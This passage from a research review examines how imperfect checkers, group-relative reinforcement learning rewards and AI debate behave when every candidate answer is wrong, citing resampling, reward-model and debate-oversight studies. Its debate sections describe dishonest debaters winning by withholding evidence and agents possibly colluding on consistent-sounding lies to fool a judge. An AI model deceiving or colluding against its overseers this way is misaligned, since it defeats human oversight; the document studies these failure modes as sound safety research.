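The share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more sampling raises the chance that some answer passes without raising the chance that a passing answer is right. In the third row, even unlimited sampling would return a right answer only 17% of the time.

A better checker does raise the share of accepted answers that are right. If it passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, 91% of the accepted answers in the third row would be right. A formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so *f* is zero. Sampling answers to a question the model can't solve then uses computing time but never produces a false acceptance.

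### Programs that pass their tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) appears to be the first paper to set out this limit in full. It studied short programming tasks from two benchmarks, each with an original set of unit tests and a much larger one. The original tests acted as the checker, and the larger set showed whether an accepted program really worked.

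Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the larger set of tests more often. This limits how much resampling can help a weak model. If 80% of its accepted programs work, and a stronger model writes a working program 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match the stronger one however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy by resampling.

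They also asked how many attempts are worth making if computing is free but a faulty program does harm. They scored a working program as +1, no program as 0, and an accepted but faulty program as a loss of up to 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. When the loss was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

Later attempts are worse because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, even though the model's chance of success on a given task stays the same. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of all tasks, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. The checker passes every working program and 25% of faulty ones, so 96% of accepted programs for easy tasks work, compared with only 37% for hard tasks.

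The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a working program that is accepted and an 11% chance of producing a faulty one that is accepted. Two rejections raise the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 97%. A third attempt then has a 15% chance of producing a working program and a 21% chance of producing a faulty one that passes. If a faulty program does as much harm as a working one does good, sampling should stop after two attempts.

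The rate at which a checker passes wrong answers also depends on which model wrote them. On one of the two benchmarks, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs written by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, who measured faulty programs as a share of accepted ones. GPT-4o writes far fewer faulty programs, but they are harder to catch. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore has to measure the checker's error rate again.

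### What real checkers do on hard questions

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later examined this limit in mathematics rather than programming. Human experts reviewed solutions that an automatic checker had approved. They judged 28% wrong when the first approved solution had taken two attempts, 35% when it had taken three or four, and 49% when it had taken five to eight. Some of these solutions probably reached the right number through faulty reasoning, so the share of wrong final answers may be lower. A language model reviewing the same kind of sample found only 24% wrong in the group that took five to eight attempts.

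*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that automatic marking accepted more answers than manual marking at every *N* (the number of answers sampled), and that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) provides the clearest test on hard questions. It replayed stored answers by Llama-3.1-8B to 414 GPQA questions, each of which the model solved less than 30% of the time, with an average of 12%. With a perfect checker and an average of two attempts per question, the test would have returned right answers to 23.3% of the questions. When the checker was a reward model, ArmorRM, with a minimum score that let 5% of wrong answers through, the test returned right answers to 1.0% of the questions and wrong answers to 7.8%.

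This result follows from the formula. ArmorRM's minimum score also let through only about 5% of the right answers, so *t* equals *f* and the share of accepted answers that are right is *p*. The observed share was 1.0 out of 8.8, or 11%, almost the same as the 12% for an unchecked attempt, so the reward model's approval did not indicate whether an answer was right.

On hard mathematics problems, a different reward model did much better, with 12.6% right answers and 7.2% wrong ones. When Bae raised the minimum score for accepting an answer so that only 1% of wrong answers passed, wrong answers fell to 1.5%, but right answers also fell, to 3.5%. A stricter minimum reduces false acceptances, but it can't compensate for a checker that separates right from wrong poorly.

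Some systems are designed to make more attempts at harder questions. Among 221 papers on dividing computing effort between questions, Bae found at least 13 whose methods do this without any rule for giving up. If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, then after *k* attempts, one more adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* to the chance of having found a right answer. This is zero if the model can't solve the question, and tiny if it almost never can. The best plan therefore gives most of the effort to questions of medium difficulty, unless the budget is large enough to make the hard ones worthwhile.

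The developer first has to know which questions the model won't get right even with more attempts. Bae had the most success using records of how a related model had done on the same questions. With a perfect checker and 16 attempts per problem, using these records raised the share of problems that one weak model solved from 14% to 27%. New questions have no such records, and estimating difficulty from the text of the question gave little or no gain.

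Better checking is the more direct remedy. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that searches a solution for possible errors and then takes 16 votes on whether each one is real. Searching smaller and smaller parts of the solution caught more wrong solutions at first, but the gains levelled off. Better checking becomes more necessary as right answers become rarer. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, argues that even a low rate of false acceptance can fill a store of accepted results with wrong ones once new valid results become scarce.

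### Raising the threshold as the list grows

A developer can also require a higher score when there are more answers to choose from. Rho and Lee tested this on the film-review task for which they had trained their reward model. A very small language model, with 270 million parameters, wrote the continuations, and a continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it more positive than negative. They recorded a failure when the reward model scored the winning continuation above zero but the classifier rated it unacceptable.

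Failures doubled from 104 with one continuation per prompt to 210 with the best of 32, while the winners' average quality, as the classifier measured it, improved. A developer who tracked only the average would have concluded that more sampling was making the system better.

To set the higher thresholds, Rho and Lee generated 150 continuations for each of 500 prompts and picked out the hard prompts, where the reward model scored fewer than 5% of continuations above zero. They pooled the scores from these prompts. If *F*(*x*) is the share of pooled scores at or below *x*, the threshold τ for a list of *N* answers satisfies

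*F*(τ)^*N* = *F*(0)

The best of *N* answers to a hard prompt then passes the threshold only as often as a single answer scores above zero. If a single answer scores above zero 5% of the time, the threshold for 32 answers must be high enough that each one has only a 0.16% chance of passing. Statisticians make the same kind of adjustment when they run many tests at once.

The program generates 16 continuations and stops if the best one scores above 0.599. If not, it generates 16 more and accepts the best of all 32 only if it scores above 0.748. Otherwise, it can return nothing. Because the program checks twice, the chance of accepting something in the 5% example is about 7%, still far below the 81% for 32 answers and a fixed threshold of zero.

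In the experiment, failures fell from 210 to 63, a drop of 70%. The thresholds caused the improvement, not the batches, since the same two batches with a fixed threshold of zero produced 225 failures. But the program also turned down many more good answers. It rejected 548 acceptable winners instead of 74, and the share of acceptable winners that it approved fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. (These counts come from tables that add up to 2,000 outcomes, although the paper mentions 1,000 test prompts.)

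The test covers only one tiny model and one task, in which "acceptable" means cheerful rather than true. The classifier that judged acceptability also supplied the scores used to simulate the raters' choices, so the reward model had learned from the same standard that the test applied. The method also relies on the reward model to identify hard prompts. If the reward model overrates some plausible kind of wrong answer, prompts that attract such answers will look easy, and their scores won't help set the thresholds.

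### Writing a new answer

A language model can read the candidates and write a new answer instead of choosing one of them, which researchers call aggregation. It might combine a correct first step from one candidate with a correct second step from another. But it might also solve the problem again without using the candidates.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) separated these possibilities by giving the same model another attempt without the candidates. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and the problems came from two 30-problem mathematics competitions. Farmanfarmaian built lists of four candidates and grouped the lists by how many candidates were right.

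| Right candidates on the list | Reads the candidates, then answers (%) | Solves the problem afresh (%) | Takes the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four candidates were wrong, the model sometimes still found the right answer, but it would have done better without seeing them. When at least two were right, reading them helped a lot, although taking the most common answer did at least as well. When exactly one was right, the model appeared to do better with the list than when solving the problem from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant.

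The model can in principle combine partial results from wrong candidates. When Farmanfarmaian built problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong candidate, the model succeeded 77% of the time with the candidates and never without them. The scoring method doesn't explain the loss either. The original rule scored the first answer in each response, which could have been a candidate's answer that the model was only discussing. A new run scored final answers instead, and there was still a 16-point gap between reading wrong candidates and solving afresh.

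One control replaced the wrong candidates with solutions to unrelated problems, and accuracy was again about 16 points lower than when the model solved the problem from scratch. Much of the harm may therefore come from showing the model a long set of solutions, whatever they contain. The displayed answers do have some influence, because changing the wrong answers shown made the model about 7 points more likely to give the new ones. But hiding the answers did not improve accuracy.

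The model also wrote much less when it had candidates to read. Its responses averaged about 1,700 tokens when it saw four wrong candidates, compared with 8,300 when it solved the problem from scratch. It may have put too little work into solving the problem itself, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Adding more wrong candidates didn't help. On one of the competitions, accuracy after reading the candidates was 25% with two wrong ones, 22% with four and 4% with eight. Part of this decline is probably due to harder problems, since a model is more likely to produce eight wrong answers to a problem it can rarely solve.

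The sample is small. The 220 lists with no right candidate came from 55 problems, and the two methods differed in accuracy on only about 20 of those problems. The result barely passed a correction for multiple tests that Farmanfarmaian devised after collecting the data. The experiment cut each candidate off at its first answer and tested a single round of reading by one small model without special training.

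Training can make aggregation more accurate overall. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read eight candidate answers and write a final one. The prompt warned that all the candidates might be wrong. On problems from one competition, the model was right 50.0% of the time, while taking the most common answer was right 45.9% of the time. At least one of the eight candidates was right for 61.4% of the problems, so the whole gain could have come from picking out correct minority answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for problems where every candidate was wrong.

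Another of their tests suggests that weak candidates can hold back even a trained model. When the candidates came from the same base model answering without extended reasoning, the trained model scored 30% on a competition. The base model scored 51% on single attempts at the same competition when it reasoned at length. Unless the trained model was also answering without extended reasoning, it would have scored higher by ignoring the candidates and solving the problems itself.

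### Choosing without knowing which case it is

A system should solve the problem afresh when all its candidates are wrong and take the most common answer when several are right, but this only works if it can tell the cases apart. Farmanfarmaian sorted the candidate lists with an answer key, which a deployed system doesn't have. Farmanfarmaian also chose how many lists of each kind to build, so the experiment doesn't show how common each kind is in practice.

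A model's confidence in its own answer is a partial clue to whether that answer is right. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its chance of success before each problem and its confidence after each attempt. A rule fitted on 100 other problems used these ratings to determine whether the model tried again. On a retry, the model saw its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, so that it wouldn't just repeat it. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts.

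The confidence ratings helped identify which problems needed more work, but they didn't reliably identify the best attempt at a given problem. Cao and colleagues therefore hid them from the model that made the final choice. That model had to select one of the existing attempts, so the system returned a wrong answer on the roughly 38% of questions where every attempt was wrong.

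## What does a model learn when the best of several wrong answers is rewarded?

Best-of-*N* only gives the winning answer to a user, but reinforcement learning also uses it to update the model that wrote it. The reward may come from an answer key, a judge's marks, a vote or a debate, and the training method turns that reward into an update. If every answer in a group is wrong, some combinations of reward and method leave the model unchanged, while others train it to repeat the highest-scoring wrong answer.

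### Grading answers against their own group

The standard form of group-relative training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, often 8 or 16 answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

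Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Some versions leave out the division.

Suppose a judge marks answers from 0 to 10, with 6 as a pass, and gives four wrong answers 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2, so subtracting only the mean gives advantages of −1, 0, 0 and +1. The update favours the answer that scored 3, although it is three points short of a pass. Four good answers that scored 7, 8, 8 and 9 would get the same advantages. Subtracting the mean removes the absolute scale this judge used, whereas scores from a model trained on comparisons have no fixed zero to lose.

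A right-or-wrong reward avoids this problem because a group of all wrong answers produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with such rewards, the standard deviation of a group's rewards also measures the strength of its learning signal. For a group of eight answers, it is 0.5 if four are right, 0.33 if one is right, and 0 if none are right.

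Such a group does no harm, but it wastes the computing time spent on it. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with 16 answers per question. About 45% of the groups had no right answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. This waste gives developers a reason to grade the wrong answers.

### When brevity decides the update

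Developers often add a smaller reward for something other than correctness, such as brevity. Correctness usually affects the update more when a group contains both right and wrong answers, but when all the answers are wrong, they differ only in the smaller reward, so that reward alone determines the update.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.3 times the share of the length limit that the answer used (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*). If four wrong answers use 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the limit, their rewards are −0.03, −0.06, −0.06 and −0.09. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Lowering the penalty from 0.3 to 0.01 would leave these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The shortest wrong answer's advantage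 is larger than the +1 that each right answer gets in a group of two right and two wrong answers with no length penalty.

The formula keeps such advantages from exceeding 4 in a group of 16, although Lee and colleagues argue that they can grow without limit as the answers become more alike in length. Even so, a difference of a few tokens can count for as much as the difference between right and wrong.

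Training Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with this reward looked successful after 400 steps. Answers to 500 mathematics problems were 41% shorter, and accuracy had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy had fallen to 68.0%. Training on correctness alone kept accuracy at 88.8%.

All-wrong groups probably caused only part of this collapse. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, fewer than 3% of groups of 16 contain no right answer, and the penalty also favours short wrong answers in groups that contain both right and wrong ones. Lee and colleagues tried giving the brevity bonus only to right answers, so that all-wrong groups again produced no update. One of the two runs stayed fairly accurate, but the other still collapsed.

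Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers is still the safer design. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that this produced shorter and more accurate answers than giving the bonus to every answer. In that experiment, rewarding wrong answers for brevity made the model's output longer, so it is hard to predict which way such a bonus will distort the output.

### Putting the pass mark into the formula

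*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small change to GRPO for graded rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, while CoRPO subtracts the mean or the pass mark, whichever is higher. For the four wrong answers, it subtracts the pass mark of 6 instead of the mean of 2.

| Score | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under CoRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 |
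| 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | +1 | −3 |

A failing answer can no longer get a positive advantage. When a group's mean exceeds the pass mark, the two methods are identical, so good answers are still scored relative to each other.

However, an answer with an advantage of −3 may not become rarer. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of some answers raises that of others, and CoRPO penalizes the answers that scored 1 and 2 more heavily. If the model could give only these answers, in the proportions seen here, the four penalties together would have the same effect as GRPO's update, and the answer that scored 3 would still become more likely.

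*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each reward depends only on the answer itself, subtracting the group's mean makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The same is true of subtracting a fixed pass mark. The two methods (without the division) therefore have the same average direction on a prompt where no group reaches the pass mark. Their individual updates still differ, as CoRPO moves probability towards answers that the group didn't contain. The methods also differ on prompts where some groups reach the pass mark.

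Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training Qwen3-8B as a judge. The model was given a question with one right and one wrong answer, and it rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward was 1 if it rated the right answer three or four points higher than the wrong one, 0.5 if one or two points higher, −1 if the two tied or the right answer was up to two points lower, and −2 if the right answer was lower still. The pass mark was 0.

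In one example, the model rated the right answer −1 and the wrong one 1, which earned a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave this backwards verdict an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO gave it −1. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the verdicts failed and still received a positive advantage.

The reward in this experiment is relative. If the right answer gets the higher rating, ratings of −1 and −2 earn as much as ratings of 2 and 1. CoRPO discourages bad rankings here, but the paired examples don't teach the judge to recognise when both answers are bad. The training data also included a few single-answer examples to keep the ratings on a stable scale.

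Garg and colleagues trained one pair of models on coding questions and another on mathematics, then tested each on both subjects. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Training subject | Same subject, GRPO (%) | Same subject, CoRPO (%) | Other subject, GRPO (%) | Other subject, CoRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

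CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the subject used for training and slightly better on the other, which Garg and colleagues interpret as better generalisation. The evidence for this is thin, because the tests contain only 196 coding items and 157 mathematics items. CoRPO's lead on the other subject was two items after coding training and one after mathematics training, counting items that a model judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts. CoRPO also learned more slowly. Halfway through coding training, it scored 75.6% on the hard coding items by this measure, against GRPO's 87.0%, though the gap had nearly closed by the end.

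Zero was an obvious pass mark for this task because it separates verdicts that favour the right answer from all others. The choice is harder when a judge gives marks out of 10. If a lenient judge gave the four wrong answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, all of them would pass with a pass mark below 6, and the answer marked 8 would get +1 again. If the pass mark is too high, CoRPO also penalises right answers.

Garg and colleagues treat the choice of mark as open. They suggest one close to both the cut-off that a well-calibrated score would have and the model's average reward on problems of medium difficulty. These two values can be far apart, and the second depends on the model's current ability rather than on what is correct.

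### Treating the most common answer as correct

Developers can also train a model on questions that have no answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Suppose that in 32 attempts at 17 × 24 the model answers 398 eighteen times, 418 ten times and 428 four times. Training then rewards 398, which makes the model more likely to give that answer and 398 more likely to be the most common answer next time. With an answer key, all 32 answers would have earned 0 because the correct answer is 408, and the model would not have changed.

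In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rewards of this kind with the true answers. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on 40 competition problems, 14,571 of the 30,281 rewarded answers (48%) were wrong. Only 221 right answers went unrewarded.

These counts put a lower limit on how often every answer was wrong. With 32 answers in a group, the false rewards must have come from at least 456 of the 1,200 groups. Any right answer in those groups went unrewarded, so at most 221 of them contained one. At least 235 groups, about a fifth of the total, therefore had no right answer, and the model still trained on the most common wrong answer in each.

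The model's accuracy on these problems still rose from 12% to 49%, because the most common answer was often right. But its mistakes also became entrenched. At the end of training, the model found a right answer within 32 attempts for only half of the problems, compared with 95% after training with an answer key. Since its average accuracy was also close to one half, it must have solved half of the problems almost every time and never solved the rest.

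A developer who tracks the share of correct rewards could miss this. Suppose 32 answers are all wrong, and the most common one, which is rewarded, appears only three times. The other 29 correctly earn 0, so 29 of the 32 rewards are correct, but all three positive rewards are false. In another of Shen and colleagues' runs, with a small mathematics model, about 94% of rewards were correct throughout, and false positive rewards made up 82% of the errors in the last part of the run.

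Shen and colleagues reduced the false rewards by training a separate checker on a small set of questions with known answers. The checker examines the most common answer and, if it rejects that one, the second most common. If it rejects both, no answer earns a reward and the group produces no update. In the run on the 40 competition problems, false rewards fell from 14,571 to 1,085, but unrewarded right answers rose from 221 to 2,956.

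### When ranking failures helps

Rewarding the best of several wrong answers makes sense if a better wrong answer is a step towards the right one. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by calculating 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, but adds them incorrectly and gets 398. A judge who prefers this to an unexplained 428 because of the working encourages a method that gives 408 once the addition is corrected. But if the judge prefers it because 398 is closer or looks tidier, the judge might reward a lucky guess just as much.

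This is also an argument against penalising the whole of every wrong answer. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that some wrong answers to mathematics questions were partly right, and proposed penalising only selected parts of them. CoRPO would penalise the two correct multiplications along with the faulty addition.

Programming is a good setting for studying this question because a program can pass some of its unit tests and fail others. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared partial credit, a reward for the share of tests passed, with a reward only for passing them all. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning. By the end, the two versions solved 40.9% and 40.6% of problems on a single attempt, and the partial-credit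 version solved slightly fewer when each had 16 attempts. Switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training gave no clear advantage either.

Li and colleagues explain that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress, because a crude shortcut may pass most tests while a nearly correct program with one small bug fails many. When no program in a group passes everything, the updates from partly successful programs tend to point in different directions and cancel out.

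Partial credit can work better if it favours the hard tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that on 53% of the problems in one training set, more than nine-tenths of the tests were easy for the model. If every test counts equally, a program that passes nine easy tests out of ten beats one that passes seven easy tests and the hard one, even though the second may contain the idea the first is missing. Their method gives more weight to tests that few programs pass and adds a separate reward for passing them all. It raised first-attempt accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

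A relative signal can also help without measuring progress. Feng and colleagues penalised wrong answers more heavily the more confident the model was in them. When every answer in a group is wrong, the least confident ones therefore get a positive advantage. This moves the model away from its most likely mistake, whereas majority voting would move it closer. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a smaller model. They gave all-wrong groups a quarter of the usual weight because confidence is weaker evidence than an answer key.

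If a reliable checker is available, developers can instead generate more answers to find a right one. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes a method that uses rankings to learn from groups of answers where ordinary GRPO learns nothing, but GRPO performed about as well when the groups were large enough. When a small first group contains no right answer, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) generates more, for example 20, and trains only on the right ones among them. This discards more than 95% of the extra answers, and it can't help with questions that the model never gets right. A developer who ranks failures on those questions should check, using similar problems with known answers, whether higher-scoring failures lead to more right answers later.

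## What happens in a debate when neither side is right?

Developers can also base the training reward on a debate between two AI agents. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge follow a rule such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the agent's opening answer.

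In theory the judge doesn't need to decide how good an answer must be to be accepted, because the opponent can offer a better one whenever it exists. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday destination. If one agent says Alaska and there is a better destination, the other agent can name it and win. An agent can therefore be sure of winning only by naming the best destination, and the judge only has to compare two destinations at a time. Similarly, an agent that answers 398 to 17 × 24 should lose to one that answers 408 and shows the working. After enough training, both agents should answer 408.

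This argument rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It also requires one of the agents to refute the lie. If neither agent can work out 408, neither will offer it.

### What the honest side has to be able to do

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem about yes-or-no questions. One agent argues for yes and the other for no, and the judge is a fast algorithm that can check only a small step. If both agents play perfectly, the right side wins on any question in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

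One example is counting the primes below a large number. An agent gives the total, along with the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first agent then splits that half in the same way. About 20 splits reduce a range of about a million to a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

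The opponent can win this debate without knowing the right total, since it only has to find the half with the error. Its victory shows only that the first total was wrong, and if it had proposed a different total, nobody would have tested it. Refuting one answer proves the other only when one of them must be right, as with "yes" and "no", so refuting 398 doesn't prove 418. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a contest between two answers that may both be false.

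The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that, in this kind of debate, the judge has to assume that at least one debater is honest, and that debater must also be capable enough. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original framework allows the honest side an exponential number of steps, which no real system could carry out on a large problem. Its protocols require far fewer steps from the honest side, even against an opponent with exponentially many.

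An honest debater may lose if the debate is too short to prove the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the world as a list of features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the debaters can reveal to the judge. Suppose the question is whether ten particular features are all 1. They are, but the honest debater has time to reveal only six, so the dishonest debater can win by not revealing the other four. The judge puts the chance that those four are all 1 at (1/2)^4, or about 6%, and rules for the wrong side.

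For another question in this model, the best strategy is to give the wrong answer ½, unless one debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. Something similar would happen if the question were whether the number of 1s is odd, because a judge who is missing even one feature can't tell. So even knowledgeable, well-trained debaters may sometimes both give wrong answers, because that is their best way to win.

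### 398 against 428

Suppose one agent answers 398, the other answers 428, and neither knows that the product is 408. The agent defending 428 points out that 24 is divisible by 4, so the product must be too. This rules out 398 but not 428. The agent defending 398 is now losing, so it replies that the product must also be divisible by 3, which rules out both answers. The judge now has proof that both agents are wrong but must still name a winner. A reasonable judge might choose 428 because it failed one test instead of two, although 398 is closer to 408.

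Both agents had good reason to attack. Suppose the judge rules for whichever answer survives, and tosses a coin if both survive or both fail. If the opponent has exposed no error in an agent's answer, exposing an error in the opponent's answer raises the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If the opponent has already exposed an error, exposing one in return raises it from 0% to 50%. A zero-sum debate between two wrong answers can therefore produce the evidence an overseer needs to reject both, but the judge can only pick a winner.

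Training on such verdicts favours the error that is harder to expose, which is dangerous. Suppose opponents expose 398 as wrong in 90% of debates and 428 in 60%, independently. Under the same coin-toss rule, 428 wins 65% of the debates.

The incentive to attack weakens when both answers share a flaw. In the extreme case, both agents give the same answer, which the rules allow. If both say 398, neither can refute it without refuting its own answer, so both may leave it unchallenged. This could easily happen, because Irving and colleagues suggest using one model for both agents to keep them evenly matched, and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

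An agent that works out 408 halfway through the debate may also have no reason to say so. In the holiday example, an agent that says Alaska, hears Bali and then switches to Hawaii should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short by holding each agent to one line of argument, but it also means an agent can lose by correcting itself. The agent could open with 408 in a later debate on the same question and win, so training can recover as long as an agent sometimes finds the right answer in time to open with it.

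The original proposal allows a form of abstention. Agents choose their own answers, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. An agent could also answer "What is the largest prime number?" by explaining that there isn't one. But debate becomes useless if agents can always win by arguing that nothing is certain. Developers would notice if agents constantly admitted ignorance, but they might miss an agent that failed to do so when it should have.

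### Letting both sides lose

If both answers are wrong, penalising both agents seems natural. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring rule that can do this. An agent earns 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation of the previous argument, loses 2 if the opponent refutes the agent's argument, and gets 0 for conceding.

This scoring rule rewards an agent for refuting a wrong answer, but not for replacing it with another wrong one. Suppose the first agent proposes 398, and the second refutes it and proposes 428. The second agent gains 1 point and the first loses 2. If the first agent then refutes 428, it gains 1 and the second loses 2, so both finish on −1. If the second agent had refuted 398 and proposed nothing, it would have finished with 1 point.

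The penalty has to be larger than the reward, because the debate may stop before the opponent can expose a false refutation. Let *p* be the chance that the debate stops after a false refutation, and suppose the opponent always exposes the falsehood if it continues. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, a false refutation earns 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, so it is always worth trying. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

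Giving up the zero-sum rule can create other problems, though. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but worried that the agents could then collude on consistent-sounding lies. The scoring rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* creates a milder version of this problem, since an agent that fears a false but convincing refutation may concede at once instead of pointing out a real error. The essay gives little argument for preferring such scores to zero-sum ones, as its author acknowledged after discussion with a reader.

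### Experiments in which one answer is always right

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The agents could see the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. One agent claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one. The judge picked the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and ruled for the honest agent in 88.9% of debates. To choose a winner, the researchers compared the judge's scores for the two claimed digits and ignored its scores for the other eight. If both agents had lied, the ignored scores could have shown that a third digit fitted the pixels better.

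The best-known experiments with language have the same design. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question. The researchers kept only the right option and the wrong one that annotators had most often called the best distractor. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and in 74% of consultancies, where a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time.

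These judges reported a probability for each of the two answers, such as 70% and 30%, and were scored on the probability they gave the right one. The two probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a judge who had seen both answers refuted could only have entered 50% and 50%, the same as a judge who had learned nothing.

In 46% of the judges' mistakes, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve. That is plausible when someone is defending the right answer, but if it isn't among the options, the judge can't choose it however skilled the debaters are.

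In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same reading test, again with the right answer and the best distractor as the two options. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, because their persuasiveness increased more when they defended the right answer. Neither debater has this advantage when both defend wrong answers.

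Consultancy gives some idea of what happens when no one argues for the truth. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, and that consultants improved more when arguing for wrong answers. But the right answer was still among the judge's options, so a sceptical judge could choose it against the consultant's advice.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended these experiments to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Where the original test had several options, they generally kept the right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

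They also let one debater defend the answer it would have chosen, while the other had to oppose it. When the first debater chose wrongly, judges were much better at noticing than they were with a lone consultant. But with only two options, the opponent of a wrong choice always has the right answer to defend, whereas on an open question the opponent would first have to find the right answer.

More recent experiments still assume that one of the options is correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions with two possible answers on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half of them read a language model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Reading the arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it seemed to help when the model's own guess was wrong. When the researchers collected those guesses, they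 told the model that "Exactly one of the answers above is correct."

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so debate can correct people who start out mistaken. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

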